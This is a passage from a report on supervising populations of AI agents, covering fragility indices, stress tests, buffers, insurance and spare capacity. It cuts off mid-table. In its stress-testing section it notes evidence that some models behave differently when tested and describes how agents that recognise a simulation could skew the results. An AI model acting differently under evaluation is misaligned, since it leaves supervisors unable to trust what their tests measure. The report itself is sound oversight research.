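For banks, these measures usually rely on share prices, which provide a daily estimate of losses in a common unit, including losses that investors expect in the future. Agents have no share price, and an AI provider's share price mainly reflects its expected profits, not the harm its customers' agents might do to other people.

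Outside financial markets, a supervisor would have to use records of outcomes instead of prices. It could count applicants rejected by every employer, urgent patients a clinic did not see in time, or hours a service was unavailable. Each count is useful within its own field, but there is no obvious way to add rejected applicants to delayed patients. Records also include only failures that have already happened and been noticed, so they cannot give the early warning that a falling share price can.

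Outages are another source of evidence. The Financial Stability Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices were all associated with ChatGPT outages. If trading changes when a model goes offline, some traders were probably relying on it, but the change doesn't show whether those traders were making the same mistakes. The Board found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlations affect markets, and said that no direct measure of how AI models interact was available.

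### Tail liquidation and the fragility index

In a market, a supervisor can also look at what agents do together. Kohli measures this by tail liquidation, the tail loss behind his results on adoption and speed:

tail liquidation = −10,000 × (1st percentile of the five-day change in d)

Here d is the gap between the actual price and what the price would have been without the agents, averaged over all shares. The result, in basis points, is value at risk applied to the agents' effect on prices.

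Nobody can observe tail liquidation in a real market, because the same market without agents does not exist. Kohli therefore built a fragility index from things that a supervisor could observe or estimate:

fragility index = 10,000 × Y · σ · √s / (1 − κ)

- σ is the daily volatility of the market.
- s is the standard deviation of agents' net daily orders, as a fraction of the day's trading volume.
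- Y is a price impact factor, which brokers estimate from records of past trades.
- κ is the loop gain, estimated as the effect of agents' orders on the day's market return, multiplied by the effect of the previous day's return on their orders.

If σ is 1.2%, Y is 1 and s is 4%, the formula's numerator is 24. If selling 1% of a day's volume lowers the market by 0.1%, and a 1% fall makes agents sell 2% of a day's volume, then κ = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the index rises to 30.

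The index resembles the models that regulators use for fire sales, which estimate how far prices would fall if many banks had to sell similar assets. It needs much less detail, since it uses only the agents' total orders, not each client's holdings. Supervisors already collect trade records, but they would also need to know which trades came from AI agents.

### Testing the index

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets, each with 2,000 agents and randomly chosen settings. Agents managed between 0.5% and 15% of the market and used two to ten providers. The correlation between providers ranged from 0 to 0.8. The share of agents with a volatility target ranged from 0% to 100%, and price impact and trading speed varied too.

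Each market ran for five years. Kohli calculated the index and several rival measures from the first half, then used each separately to forecast tail liquidation in the second half. He fitted the forecasting equations, in logarithms, on 160 markets and applied them to the other 80. The hold-out R² measures how accurate the forecasts were on those 80, where 1 means perfect, 0 means no better than forecasting the average every time, and a negative value means worse than that.

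| Measure from the first half | Hold-out R² | Rank correlation with tail liquidation | Average error (basis points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fragility index | 0.56 | 0.80 | 39 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 | 0.79 | 39 |
| Variability of agents' net orders (s) | 0.35 | 0.63 | 49 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 | 0.50 | 51 |
| Correlation of agents' views | 0.12 | −0.38 | 55 |
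| Correlation of agents' trades | 0.01 | −0.03 | 60 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 | −0.02 | 59 |

The index was clearly the best predictor of tail liquidation, which roughly doubled when the index doubled. But its average error of 39 basis points is large relative to the median tail liquidation of 87 basis points, so the index is more useful for ranking markets by risk than for setting an exact limit.

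Including the loop gain, κ, added nothing in this test. Price impact in these markets follows the square-root law, which keeps κ small, so dividing by 1 − κ hardly changes the index. The term should matter most when κ is close to 1, but the test provides almost no evidence about that case.

The correlation of agents' views predicted tail liquidation little better than provider concentration did. Markets where agents' views were more alike tended to have less tail liquidation, which is the opposite of what a supervisor would expect. This fits Kohli's earlier finding that shared views did not raise tail losses.

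The test also favours the index in several ways. All the data are simulated, and the index uses the same square root as the simulation's pricing rule. The index includes volatility and price impact, while the other measures do not. The variability of orders reached 0.35 without them, and Kohli did not test whether adding them to the agents' market share would improve that measure as much. Each market also kept the same settings for all five years. In real markets, new models and rising adoption could make last year's orders a poor guide.

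Provider concentration is still useful to measure, because the damage in Kohli's experiment with faulty providers grew with the share of agents affected. A supervisor worried about one provider's failure should therefore track how many agents use it, even though that figure does not help forecast market-wide selling on days without such a failure.

### Pooling data without revealing clients' trades

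The fragility index needs orders from every firm, but firms don't want rivals to see their trades and must protect their clients' privacy. Kohli's solution relies on the fact that a supervisor needs only totals. To measure how alike agents' trades are, it would work as follows:

1. Each firm divides every client's net trade for the day by that client's usual trade size, so that large accounts do not dominate. It also caps extreme values.
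2. Each firm adds up its clients' figures.
3. Every pair of firms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. Suppose three firms have totals of 40, −10 and 25. After this step they might submit 220, −235 and 70. These reveal nothing about the individual totals but still add up to 55.
4. The system adds random noise to the sum before the supervisor sees it, so that nobody can work out whether a particular client traded.

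The supervisor then calculates

effective number = N² / (average squared daily sum − variance of the noise)

This works because the average squared sum grows with the correlation between clients' trades, and the supervisor knows how much the noise adds to it. With 100,000 clients and an average correlation of 0.3, the daily sum has a standard deviation of about 55,000. Noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 would increase the average square by 0.03%, which the formula subtracts. If the clients traded independently, the daily sum would have a standard deviation of 316, about a third of the noise's. The method is therefore most accurate when the correlation is high enough to matter.

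Kohli tried this on trades from his simulated market, with each agent standing for many real clients. Under the strictest privacy setting, adding or removing one client could change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.65, apart from a very small chance of a larger effect. This limit covered all 1,260 daily sums together. The median error in the effective number was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million.

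Ordinary chance causes much more error than the added noise. If the daily sums are independent and normally distributed, the estimate has a standard error of about 4% after five years and 18% after three months, even without added noise. Noise matters more when a decision depends on a single day. Kohli also used a noisy total to trigger an automatic limit on agents' trading. Under the strictest setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days with 100,000 clients, but on no extra days with 10 million.

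This method measures the correlation of trades precisely, but that correlation had almost no predictive power in the forecasting test (R² of 0.01). The method will probably be more useful for pooling the monetary value of agents' orders, which is needed to calculate the fragility index. It could also pool failure counts from hospitals or employers. However, a supervisor who sees a surge in selling cannot tell which firm's agents caused it, and has to trust that every firm reported honestly.

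### Which measures are ready to use

The table uses "new data" for information that deployers or providers could supply but that supervisors do not yet collect routinely.

| Measure | Who holds the data | Financial counterpart | Status for AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider concentration | Deployers, providers and survey firms | Concentration of lending or funding | Usable now, as a rough guide to single-provider faults |
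| Register and dependency map | Deployers, their vendors, model and cloud providers | Large-exposure reports | Usable with new data |
| Indicator score | Deployers and providers | Score for globally important banks | Usable with new data for providers; no real counterpart for single agents |
| Correlation audit | Anyone who can query the models | Comparison of banks' risk models | Usable now for models; needs new data for deployed agents |
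| Effective number from daily totals | Deployers | Diversification of a portfolio | Usable with new data |
| ΔCoVaR | Deployers, in failure records | Same measure, from share prices | Usable with new data, as a warning sign |
| Marginal expected shortfall | Deployers and the people harmed | Same measure, from share prices | Usable with new data, within one field at a time |
| Systemic expected shortfall | Nobody | Same measure, from share prices and leverage | No real counterpart, as agents have no capital |
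| Fragility index | Trading firms, brokers and exchanges | Fire-sale models | Usable with new data in markets; no real counterpart elsewhere |
| Tail liquidation | Nobody outside a simulation | Value at risk | No real counterpart that a supervisor can observe |

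## Stress tests for populations of agents

Most of these measures rely on records of what agents have already done, and those records contain no crisis in which AI agents played a large part. Financial regulators also have few crises to learn from, so they use stress tests, in which they invent a crisis and work out what it would do to the banks. A supervisor of AI agents could go further and put the agents themselves into the invented crisis.

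### From one bank to the whole system

The Bank of England's *Stress testing major UK banks and building societies* describes the usual kind of test, which the Bank has run regularly since 2014. Several banks face the same adverse scenario at the same time:

1. The regulator writes the scenario. According to FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test*, the 2025 version covered the seven largest UK lenders and combined deep recessions at home and abroad with large falls in asset prices, higher global interest rates and misconduct costs.
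2. Each bank estimates its losses and income under the scenario.
3. The regulator deducts the net loss from the bank's capital and compares the remainder with a minimum. A bank that starts with capital worth 14% of its risk-weighted assets and loses 5 points ends at 9%. If the minimum is 7%, it passes.
4. A bank that falls short has to raise capital or reduce its risks.

Because every bank faces the same scenario, this test can reveal common exposures. If all seven banks have financed the same property developers, the losses appear in all seven results. But in the basic version, the scenario does not change when the banks react to it, so if all seven sell the same bonds, the bond price stays at the level the regulator set.

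The Bank of England (2024) included such reactions in its system-wide exploratory scenario, the first exercise of its kind. It asked roughly 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, how they would respond to ten working days of severe market stress after a geopolitical shock. In the first round, firms modelled their losses and reported what they would sell and whom they would ask for loans. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and compared what the firms expected of one another. It then gave the firms a harsher scenario based on their collective answers, with a larger rise in companies' borrowing costs and tighter lending, and asked how their plans would change.

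The main finding was that the firms' collective actions amplified the shock. Many funds expected to borrow more cash against their government bonds, but banks were generally unwilling to lend more, so plans that looked reasonable separately could not all work. The market for sterling corporate bonds came under the most pressure. Some of the selling began with leveraged funds that pension schemes use to match their investments to the pensions they owe. Regulators had made these funds hold larger buffers after a crisis in 2022, and in the exercise the buffers absorbed the first losses. The funds then asked pension schemes for money to rebuild the buffers, and the schemes raised some of it by selling corporate bonds faster than others wanted to buy them. A test of the funds alone would have found them safe and missed the effect of these sales on the bond market.

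The exercise had limits that matter for AI agents too. Firms reported what they thought they would do, but might act differently in a real panic. The results also depended on firms' positions on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then net lenders of cash in the market for loans against UK government bonds, but had become large net borrowers by the time the Bank published its report 13 months later. The Bank launched a second exercise, on private markets, in December 2025 (Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*).

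A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to its cause. UK regulators require banks to identify events that would make their business plans unviable and assess how likely those events are. This approach suits AI agents because there is little history to draw plausible scenarios from. A supervisor may not know which news report would set off a wave of selling, but can specify how much selling would be too much and search for a report that would cause it.

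### What authorities are testing now

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended stress tests specifically for AI. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied for the Bank on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and markets, and adding AI to its cyber and operational tests. It was also working with foreign authorities to simulate when trading agents might amplify a crisis by herding.

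The scenario analysis feeds into the Bank's existing stress tests, and the letter does not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. The work on herding is research and sets no pass mark for firms. Breeden also uses "herding" for correlated behaviour in general, so the simulations may cover agents that merely react alike. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" (Bruce, 2026, in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

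The operational test is further along. In April 2026 the Bank began examining what would happen if a cloud company and other outside suppliers were disrupted, and it plans to publish its findings in summer 2027 (Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*). Important financial firms take part voluntarily, and companies that the Bank does not regulate can join as observers and advisers. The test closely matches the risk that a model provider goes offline, but it fits a faulty update less well because the agents would keep running.

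The simulations of trading agents are part of Project Logos, which the BIS launched on 4 June 2026 with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will compare the models' decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same controlled conditions, and look for what makes decisions more or less correlated. The project's poster also lists examining amplification under stress and trying out interventions as aims.

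The rule-following managers are a useful comparison because automatic risk rules caused most of the market-wide selling in Saurabh Kohli's simulation. If both kinds of manager amplify a shock equally, replacing the language models would not help. But Logos is a proof of concept with agents that the researchers build, so it can show how such agents might behave but not how firms' deployed agents would. The partners have yet to publish results, and Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) still described the work as under way on 27 November.

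### A stress test step by step

A test of deployed agents could combine the common scenario of a bank test with the rounds of the system-wide exercise:

1. Sample agents as firms actually run them, with the same model version, instructions, tools and risk rules. Agents with more power to act need heavier sampling. In an October survey that Business Quarter reports, 46% of UK financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.
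2. Fix one shock for all of them, such as a news report, an outage or a fall in prices.
3. Give each agent the shock alone and record what it does.
4. Put all the agents in one simulated market, clinic or payment system, where each one's actions change what the others see.
5. Repeat for several rounds, until the agents stop reacting or a time limit expires.
6. Run the whole test again with other mixes of models and other instructions.
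7. Compare the joint result with the sum of the results from step 3.

Suppose ten agents hold the same bond, which trades at 100. Bad news lowers both its true value and its price to 96. Each agent that sells lowers the price by another 1. Two agents sell if the price is 96 or less, three sell at 94 or less, another three at 91 or less, and the last two at 85 or less. (Language models have no such fixed triggers, so a supervisor would have to run them to see how they react.) Each firm's own test allows its client to lose up to 10%.

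When each agent faces the news alone, only the two most sensitive ones sell. Each sale by itself takes the price to 95, so no client loses more than 5% and all ten agents pass. Adding the effects of both sales predicts a final price of 94, but the joint test gives a different result.

| Round | Price at the start | Agents that sell | Price at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 96 | 2 | 94 |
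| 2 | 94 | 3 | 91 |
| 3 | 91 | 3 | 88 |
| 4 | 88 | 0 | 88 |

The agents lower the price by 8 instead of the predicted 2, and a client who still holds the bond has lost 12%.

A reverse stress test of the same agents would identify the smallest shock that takes the price below 90. A fall to 97 triggers no sales, but a fall to 96 triggers sales that take the price to 88. A supervisor who tested only the fall to 97 would have had no warning of those sales.

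The comparison in step 7 detects feedback, but it can miss shared errors. Suppose a false report persuades all ten agents to sell even when they are alone. The individual results then add up to a predicted price of 86, and the joint test also gives 86. The two results agree, although the population has done even more damage than before. The supervisor therefore needs to check both the size of the predicted fall and the gap between prediction and result. Nagaraj and Lee propose a related check for a fleet, comparing a bottom-up assessment with a top-down stress projection.

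The supervisor can also tell whether withdrawals are a cascade or a run by hiding the agents' actions from one another or by removing the cost of staying while others leave. A record of the withdrawals alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

Step 6 helps find the cause. If the three agents that sell at 94 switch to a model that waits until 85, the price stops falling at 94. If changing their instructions has the same effect, the firms have a cheaper remedy. Whether the model or the instructions matter more probably depends on the task. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents exchanged books on behalf of the company's employees. Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with other models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. That was a small market with no crisis, so the result does not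 contradict Kohli's finding about risk rules.

Language models also vary from run to run, so one joint test is not enough. If a collapse happens in 1% of runs, a supervisor who does 100 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 300 runs, the chance falls to 5%. If each run has 1,000 agents and four rounds, 300 runs require 1.2 million decisions, which is feasible for software but not for a panel of traders.

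### How far to trust the results

The main advantage of such a test is that it can use the real agents. A supervisor can copy an agent and run it through the same simulated trading morning hundreds of times, changing one detail each time. A human trader, by contrast, would remember the previous attempt and know that no money was at stake.

The market is still invented. If each sale in the example lowered the price by 0.5 instead of 1, the first two sales would take it only to 95 and nobody else would sell. The total fall would be 5% instead of 12%, with the same agents. Kohli's results were also sensitive to his assumptions about price impact, so a supervisor would need to repeat the test with a range of assumptions.

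Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in testing than in real life. A simulated market contains plenty of clues, such as companies that do not exist or news that only one source reports. If the three agents that sell at 94 shared a model, recognised the test and did not sell, the price would stop falling at 94. The supervisor would measure a fall of 6%, half the true figure.

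Test detection is a worse problem for a population than for a single agent, because every copy of a model is likely to detect the same clues. The resulting error is shared, so adding more copies or runs does not average it out. A safety margin does not easily correct for it either, because the direction of the error is uncertain. An agent that suspects a test may become more careful, or it may take more risks because it believes the money is not real.

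Testers can partly check a simulation by replaying a recent day that is not in the models' training data and comparing the agents' simulated orders with those they actually placed. A large difference would show that the simulation is misleading. A close match on a calm day is weaker evidence that the simulation is reliable, since the agents might still recognise that a simulated crisis is invented and behave differently.

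Firms will not want to hand over their agents' instructions and tools, but they could run the agents on their own computers. In each round, the supervisor would send out prices and news, and the firms would return only orders. A firm might enter a more cautious agent than the one its clients use, but the same check, replaying a past day, could expose the substitution.

Test results will also go out of date. The Bank of England's first system-wide exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, but a provider can change a model overnight, as Anthropic did when it added a filter to Fable 5. Supervisors would therefore need tests that run automatically after each important change. They would also have to keep some scenarios secret, since firms could adjust their agents to pass any they had seen.

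Attackers make stress testing harder because they can look for shocks that nobody tested. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of an arms race, defenders must keep improving detection as attackers become more capable, while deleting a dangerous capability protects against attackers however capable they are. A test showing that agents catch this year's fraudulent messages may therefore be of little use next year, but one showing that they cannot make large transfers should remain informative for longer, provided nobody restores the permission.

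### What would count as passing

All ten agents in the example passed their own tests, so the pass mark for the population has to apply to something they share. The Bank of England's operational tests are a precedent. Its Financial Policy Committee has set an impact tolerance for payments and settlement, a limit on the disruption it considers acceptable, whichever firm is responsible. The equivalent for agents might be a limit on how much money they withdraw from a bank in an hour, or a minimum share of urgent patients who get clinic appointments in time.

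In a market, the limit should apply to how far the price falls below the true value, not to the whole fall. If the news had made the bond worth 88, the agents would have been right to sell. The designer of a simulation knows the true value and can run the market without the agents, so they can measure Kohli's tail liquidation.

A supervisor might require that the price fall no more than 3 below the true value in 99% of runs. The ten agents fail this test because they push the price 8 below. The supervisor would also have to run the test with both true and false reports, because agents that never sold would pass with false reports but fail their clients when the news was true.

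Deciding who should change after a failed test is harder. In the example, removing the two agents that sell at 96 would prevent the whole 8-point fall that the agents cause. Removing the three that sell at 94 would prevent 6 points, and removing the three that sell at 91 would prevent 3. Unlike ΔCoVaR, these figures measure cause, but they add up to 17 points for a fall of 8. A supervisor could use them to find the most effective change, but would still need a rule for dividing the cost among the firms.

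## Buffers and what could replace capital

A bank that fails a stress test has to raise capital or reduce its risks. An AI agent has no capital to raise, so after a failed test a supervisor would need something else to absorb the damage. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no such buffer can exist for the worst harm. Their argument is strong for harm that money cannot repair, but weaker for financial losses, including their main example.

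### What capital does

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, and losses use it up before they reach depositors. Banks charge enough interest to cover the losses they expect on average. Regulators set capital requirements to absorb losses above that average.

A fixed requirement can force a bank to sell assets, as in the earlier example of capped holdings, and a countercyclical buffer is meant to prevent this. Suppose a bank with assets of 100 must keep capital at 12% of assets, and 2 of those 12 percentage points are the buffer. A loss of 1 reduces its capital to 11.1% of assets, so it would have to sell assets worth about 7 to meet the requirement. If the regulator cancels the buffer, the requirement drops to 10% and the bank doesn't have to sell anything. Regulators raise the buffer when lending is growing fast and banks can most easily build up capital. The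 Bank of England cut the UK buffer rate from 1% to zero in March 2020.

Agents with automatic risk rules could keep a similar reserve. In the earlier example of a volatility rule, a portfolio at its limit of 1.2% a day lost 4%, and the agent had to sell 21% of the client's shares. If the agent normally held about a sixth fewer shares, keeping the portfolio's volatility at 1%, the same market fall would raise its estimate to only 1.27%, and it would sell about 5%. This works only if the rule lets volatility rise to the limit in a crisis. If the rule always required a return to 1%, the agent would still sell 21%. The client also earns less in good years because they own fewer shares, and the reserve does not pay for anybody's losses.

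### Why safeguards do not work like capital

Capital can cover any of a bank's losses because they are all measured in money. A faulty agent might expose customers' records, send a payment to the wrong account and break a reporting rule in one session. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible exchange rate between these harms, and that setting one hides a value judgement in a number. Courts and insurers already put prices on such harms, so their claim is weaker where a price is settled.

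In place of capital, a deployer has safeguards such as human review, the ability to undo actions, and limits on what an agent may do. Unlike capital, which can cover any kind of loss, these safeguards are not interchangeable. A firm cannot use its reviewers' spare time to recall a payment, for example. Each added unit of a safeguard also helps less than the one before. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, each added unit of review at first lowered the loss exceeded in 1% of sessions by $4,056, but by only $589 once the firm had plenty of review.

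The most fundamental objection to buffers is that some harm cannot be undone. Once stolen data is public, nobody can retrieve it, however much money the deployer has set aside. The deployer has to prevent such harm by making the action that would cause it impossible.

### From expected loss to expected harm

Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as

probability of default × share lost after default × exposure

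A $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of $800. Nagaraj and Lee translate this into

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody recovers. That share depends on whether the firm notices in time and can repair the damage. Reach is how many accounts, records or dollars the agent can affect. It includes those the agent could affect only through permissions it doesn't normally use but an attacker might, much as a bank counts undrawn credit lines in its exposure.

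If each step carries a chance h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one in T steps is

1 − (1 − h)^T

With h at 0.4%, the probability of at least one harmful action is 4.7% in a 12-step session and 9.2% in a 24-step session. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the steps more than doubles the probability, but the formula gives slightly less than double. The formula also assumes that the steps are independent, and it counts a session with three harmful actions the same as a session with one.

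The next table applies the probabilities and recovery rates from their simulation to a harmful action that costs $10,000. An attacker manipulates the agent in 3% of sessions.

| | Ordinary session | Session under attack | Average over all sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a harmful action per step | 0.4% | 18% | |
| Chance of at least one in 12 steps | 4.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of harm not recovered | 15% | 75% | 16.8% |
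| Reach, relative to normal | 1 | 2.5 | 1.045 |
| Expected harm | $70 | $17,017 | $579 |

Multiplying the three averages in the last column gives only $128, less than a quarter of the true figure of $579, because the high values all occur in the same sessions. An attack makes harmful actions more likely, hides them from the firm and extends the agent's reach at the same time. In the full simulation, which also includes rare large transfers that nobody can reverse, multiplying the averages gave $838, while the true figure was $1,775. One session in a thousand lost more than about $373,000, or 210 times the true average.

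A risk department that measured the three factors separately, perhaps in different teams, would make this mistake without noticing. If the attack works on a model that many firms share, those firms will all have underestimated the risk in the same sessions.

### Whether only prevention helps

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that prevention is the only safeguard that reduces irreversible harm from a single agent. In their example, an agent makes an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000 in about 0.59% of sessions. Those sessions make up 59% of the worst 1% of sessions, so the average loss in the worst 1% is at least about $29,700, while the firm accepts no more than $2,500. Review and reversal have no effect on such a transfer in the model, so no amount of either would meet the firm's limit. The cheapest acceptable design removes the agent's ability to make 99% of these transfers.

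For a fleet on a shared model, the avoidable part of this harm is proportional to

share of agents exposed to the common shock × share of dangerous actions still possible

Halving one factor has the same effect as halving the other, and adding agents has no effect. This result follows from applying the earlier floor theorem to harm that nobody can undo.

The result depends partly on the assumption that review cannot intercept the transfer, but in the simulation review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines. Nagaraj and Lee accept that if review stops a share q of these transfers, the guaranteed minimum is multiplied by (1 − q). At 90%, it falls from $29,700 to $2,970, barely above the firm's limit. The minimum is conservative, because many transfers are much larger than $50,000. The simulated figure without prevention was about $148,000, and review would have to stop more than 98%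 of the transfers to bring it within the limit. Reviewers are unlikely to manage this when a shared fault sends them thousands of suspicious actions on the same morning.

The line between review and prevention is also unclear. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention when a firm sends irreversible actions through a separate process with its own authorisation. A rule that a person must approve every payment above $50,000 could count as either. If every control applied before an action counts as prevention, the conclusion is close to true by definition. It is still useful to designers because it implies that they should stop relying on alarms that go off after the money has left.

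A bigger difficulty is that a lost transfer, typically $80,000 in the simulation, is a loss of money, and capital could absorb it without reversing it, as it does when a bank's borrower goes bankrupt. With review alone, about 660 sessions in a million ended in such a transfer, which comes to about $53 million a year for a firm with a million sessions. Removing the permission would probably cost the firm less, but somebody could still hold reserves against that loss. All these parameters are illustrative, so they can't show which option is cheaper for a real deployer.

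### Losses that money can absorb

Cecchetti and colleagues take nearly the opposite view for finance. They think existing tools, including capital, are probably sufficient if regulators recalibrate them. In their view, capital for operational risk should reflect more frequent and sophisticated cyberattacks, and supervisors could demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI imprudently. They also suggest making AI providers bear part of the losses, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own wealth into their funds. The law would first have to make clear who is responsible for what an AI system does. They concede that provider concentration and uniform models may require changes beyond the current framework.

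Capital held by a firm that deploys agents can compensate the firm's own clients, but not other investors whose shares fell because thousands of agents sold at once.

Insurers already cover many losses from agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on translating an agent's observed behaviour into the loss figures insurers need for contracts. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) catalogues 26 insurance products and exclusions, including liability policies of $25 million and $50 million. None of the products covers the failure of a shared model across many policyholders.

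Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 firms cover of $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, reserves of about $21 million are enough in all but one year in a thousand. If every claim comes from the same provider's failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is unchanged, but the reserve has to be almost 50 times as large. Tom's Hardware reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from one upstream failure.

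In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers for now. Trout works for the company that sells the $50 million policy. The paper estimates that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. For the largest losses, it suggests a mutual insurer owned by model developers, government guarantees, or catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. No such bond exists for AI, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, because nobody has agreed on an event that would trigger payment. A trigger is hard to define because a six-hour outage that might ruin one firm could go unnoticed at another.

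Insurance can also be procyclical. Trout and colleagues note that insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the 11 September 2001 attacks, which froze construction and grounded aircraft. If insurers withdrew AI cover after a first big failure, firms might have to switch off agents that were working properly. Bank regulators can release a capital buffer in a slump, but they can't make an insurer renew a policy.

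A charge on deployers could discourage the exposure as well as pay for it. In the earlier example of a mixed fleet, only the agents on the shared model did more harm than usual on the fleet's worst days, so a charge based on that extra harm would fall entirely on the shared model's users. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists practical obstacles to taxing AI, including measurement, who ends up bearing the cost, and activity moving out of the tax's reach. Measurement may be the worst obstacle here, because the charge depends on how the fleet behaves on very bad days, which have rarely or never happened.

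### Spare capacity and Power Banking

When a model goes offline, customers mainly need the service to continue, so the useful buffer is spare capacity, such as a second model that the firm keeps ready. If each of two models is unavailable 1% of the time and their outages are independent, both are down for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one alone. If a tenth of the first model's downtime also affects the second, perhaps because both run on the same cloud, both are down for almost nine hours a year.

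A backup model can make the same mistakes as the main one and still be useful in an outage, because it only has to be available. But the firm must have tested its agents on the backup, with the same tools and instructions. Otherwise, switching to the backup may replace the outage with a fault that is harder to notice.

Breeden raised a more demanding version in June. She asked whether regulated firms need "enhanced recovery options" for their core systems, and compared these with the protections used when a bank fails financially. Deposit insurance lets customers reach their money, and certain debts can absorb losses so that a large bank keeps operating. The operational equivalents might be a completely separate fail-over system, the ability to rebuild a compromised system from bare hardware, or an arrangement for one institution to take over another's basic functions. She had cyberattacks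 in mind, and raised these as questions, not as policy. A separate system helps against an attack only if the attacker cannot reach it through the same model or supplier.

Her example of one institution stepping in for another was Ukraine's Power Banking. The country's central bank, the NBU, set it up in December 2022 with all 14 systemically important banks, after Russian missile attacks caused blackouts. The network began with more than 1,000 branches that had their own power supply, backup communications, and extra cash and staff. In a blackout, these branches offer every bank's customers a few urgent services, mainly cash, payments and currency exchange. The banks also opened their cash machines to one another's customers.

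Ukraine's central bank, the NBU, set the amount of spare capacity each bank had to provide. By early 2023, it had told every bank to contribute 35% of its branches, and the network had grown to 1,827 branches, or 40% of all those outside the war zone and occupied areas. Participating banks must treat other banks' customers as their own, including in the fees they charge, according to Euromoney's *What Ukraine can teach the world's banks*. Interfax-Ukraine's *All branches of Power Banking network operate in Chernihiv, Kyiv* (2025) reports that the network had 2,396 branches by October 2025 and that all 33 in Chernihiv were working after a blackout there. By February 2026, the state-owned Oschadbank alone had 442 branches in the network (Oschadbank, 2026).

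Firms that deploy agents could copy the short list and the quota. Taking over a rival's customers would be harder because, while any bank can hand out the same banknotes, an advice agent needs the client's instructions, permission and a record of their holdings before it can act. Firms would have to agree beforehand on a common format for this information. Generators work in Power Banking because they do not depend on the grid that failed. For agents, the closest equivalent to a generator is probably trained staff, simple software, or an open-weight model run on the firm's own computers, since another commercial provider may share a supplier with the first.

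### If everyone switched at once

How much capacity the remaining providers would need depends on the size of the one that fails. If a provider with a share s of all the work fails, the others have to increase their output by

s / (1 − s)

to replace it. The table applies this to the market shares given earlier and then supposes that every surviving provider has 20% of spare capacity.

| Provider that fails | Share of work | Extra output the others need | Displaced work they can take |
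| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest in the consumer market | 80.5% | 413% | 5% |
| Largest in the enterprise market | 40% | 67% | 30% |
| One of five equal providers | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| One of ten equal providers | 10% | 11% | All of it |

These shares measure chatbot use and spending, not computing load. The calculation also assumes that any model can do any of the work, and the 20% is a guess. Even so, the other providers would need a very large amount of spare capacity to replace the biggest one in either market.

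*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* notes that a second supplier helps only if its capacity is "real rather than nominal". A provider may sell the same reserve to ten customers, reasonably assuming that they will not all need it at once. Funds in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise had the same problem when they planned to borrow from banks that were unwilling to lend more. A supervisor could check for this problem by collecting firms' fail-over plans and adding up the work they would send to each provider.

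Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely than they have so far. If they do, they could require providers to hold a reserve of computing capacity, as Ukraine's central bank did with branches. Providers could use the reserve for training or other work that can be interrupted in an emergency. Like a countercyclical buffer, the reserve would help only if the authority let providers draw on it in an emergency.

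A short list of urgent services, drawn up in advance, would make a limited reserve more useful. Suppose the largest enterprise provider failed and the others could take on 30% of its work. They could keep payments and hospital bookings running if those services made up less than 30% of that work and already had priority over less urgent uses, such as marketing emails.

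## Diversity requirements, staggered actions and circuit breakers

Buffers and spare capacity help after many agents have failed together, but a supervisor could also try to make joint failures smaller. It could vary agents' reasoning by requiring more model providers, more personalised advice or random noise in forecasts. It could also limit how much agents act together, through varied risk limits, slower trading or a cap on their combined trades. Saurabh Kohli tested both approaches in his simulated market, and only changes to how agents act reduced market-wide selling.

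### Testing each measure on the same market

Kohli compared simulations that differed only in the measure he was testing. The underlying share returns, clients and random influences on agents' views were the same. Agents managed 5% of the market and used providers in the same proportions as today's consumer market. The table shows the change in tail liquidation, which is the five-day fall due to agents that is exceeded only in the worst 1% of cases. The last column shows the change in clients' average return, after trading costs and a deduction for risk.

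| Measure | Change in tail liquidation | Change for clients (basis points a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
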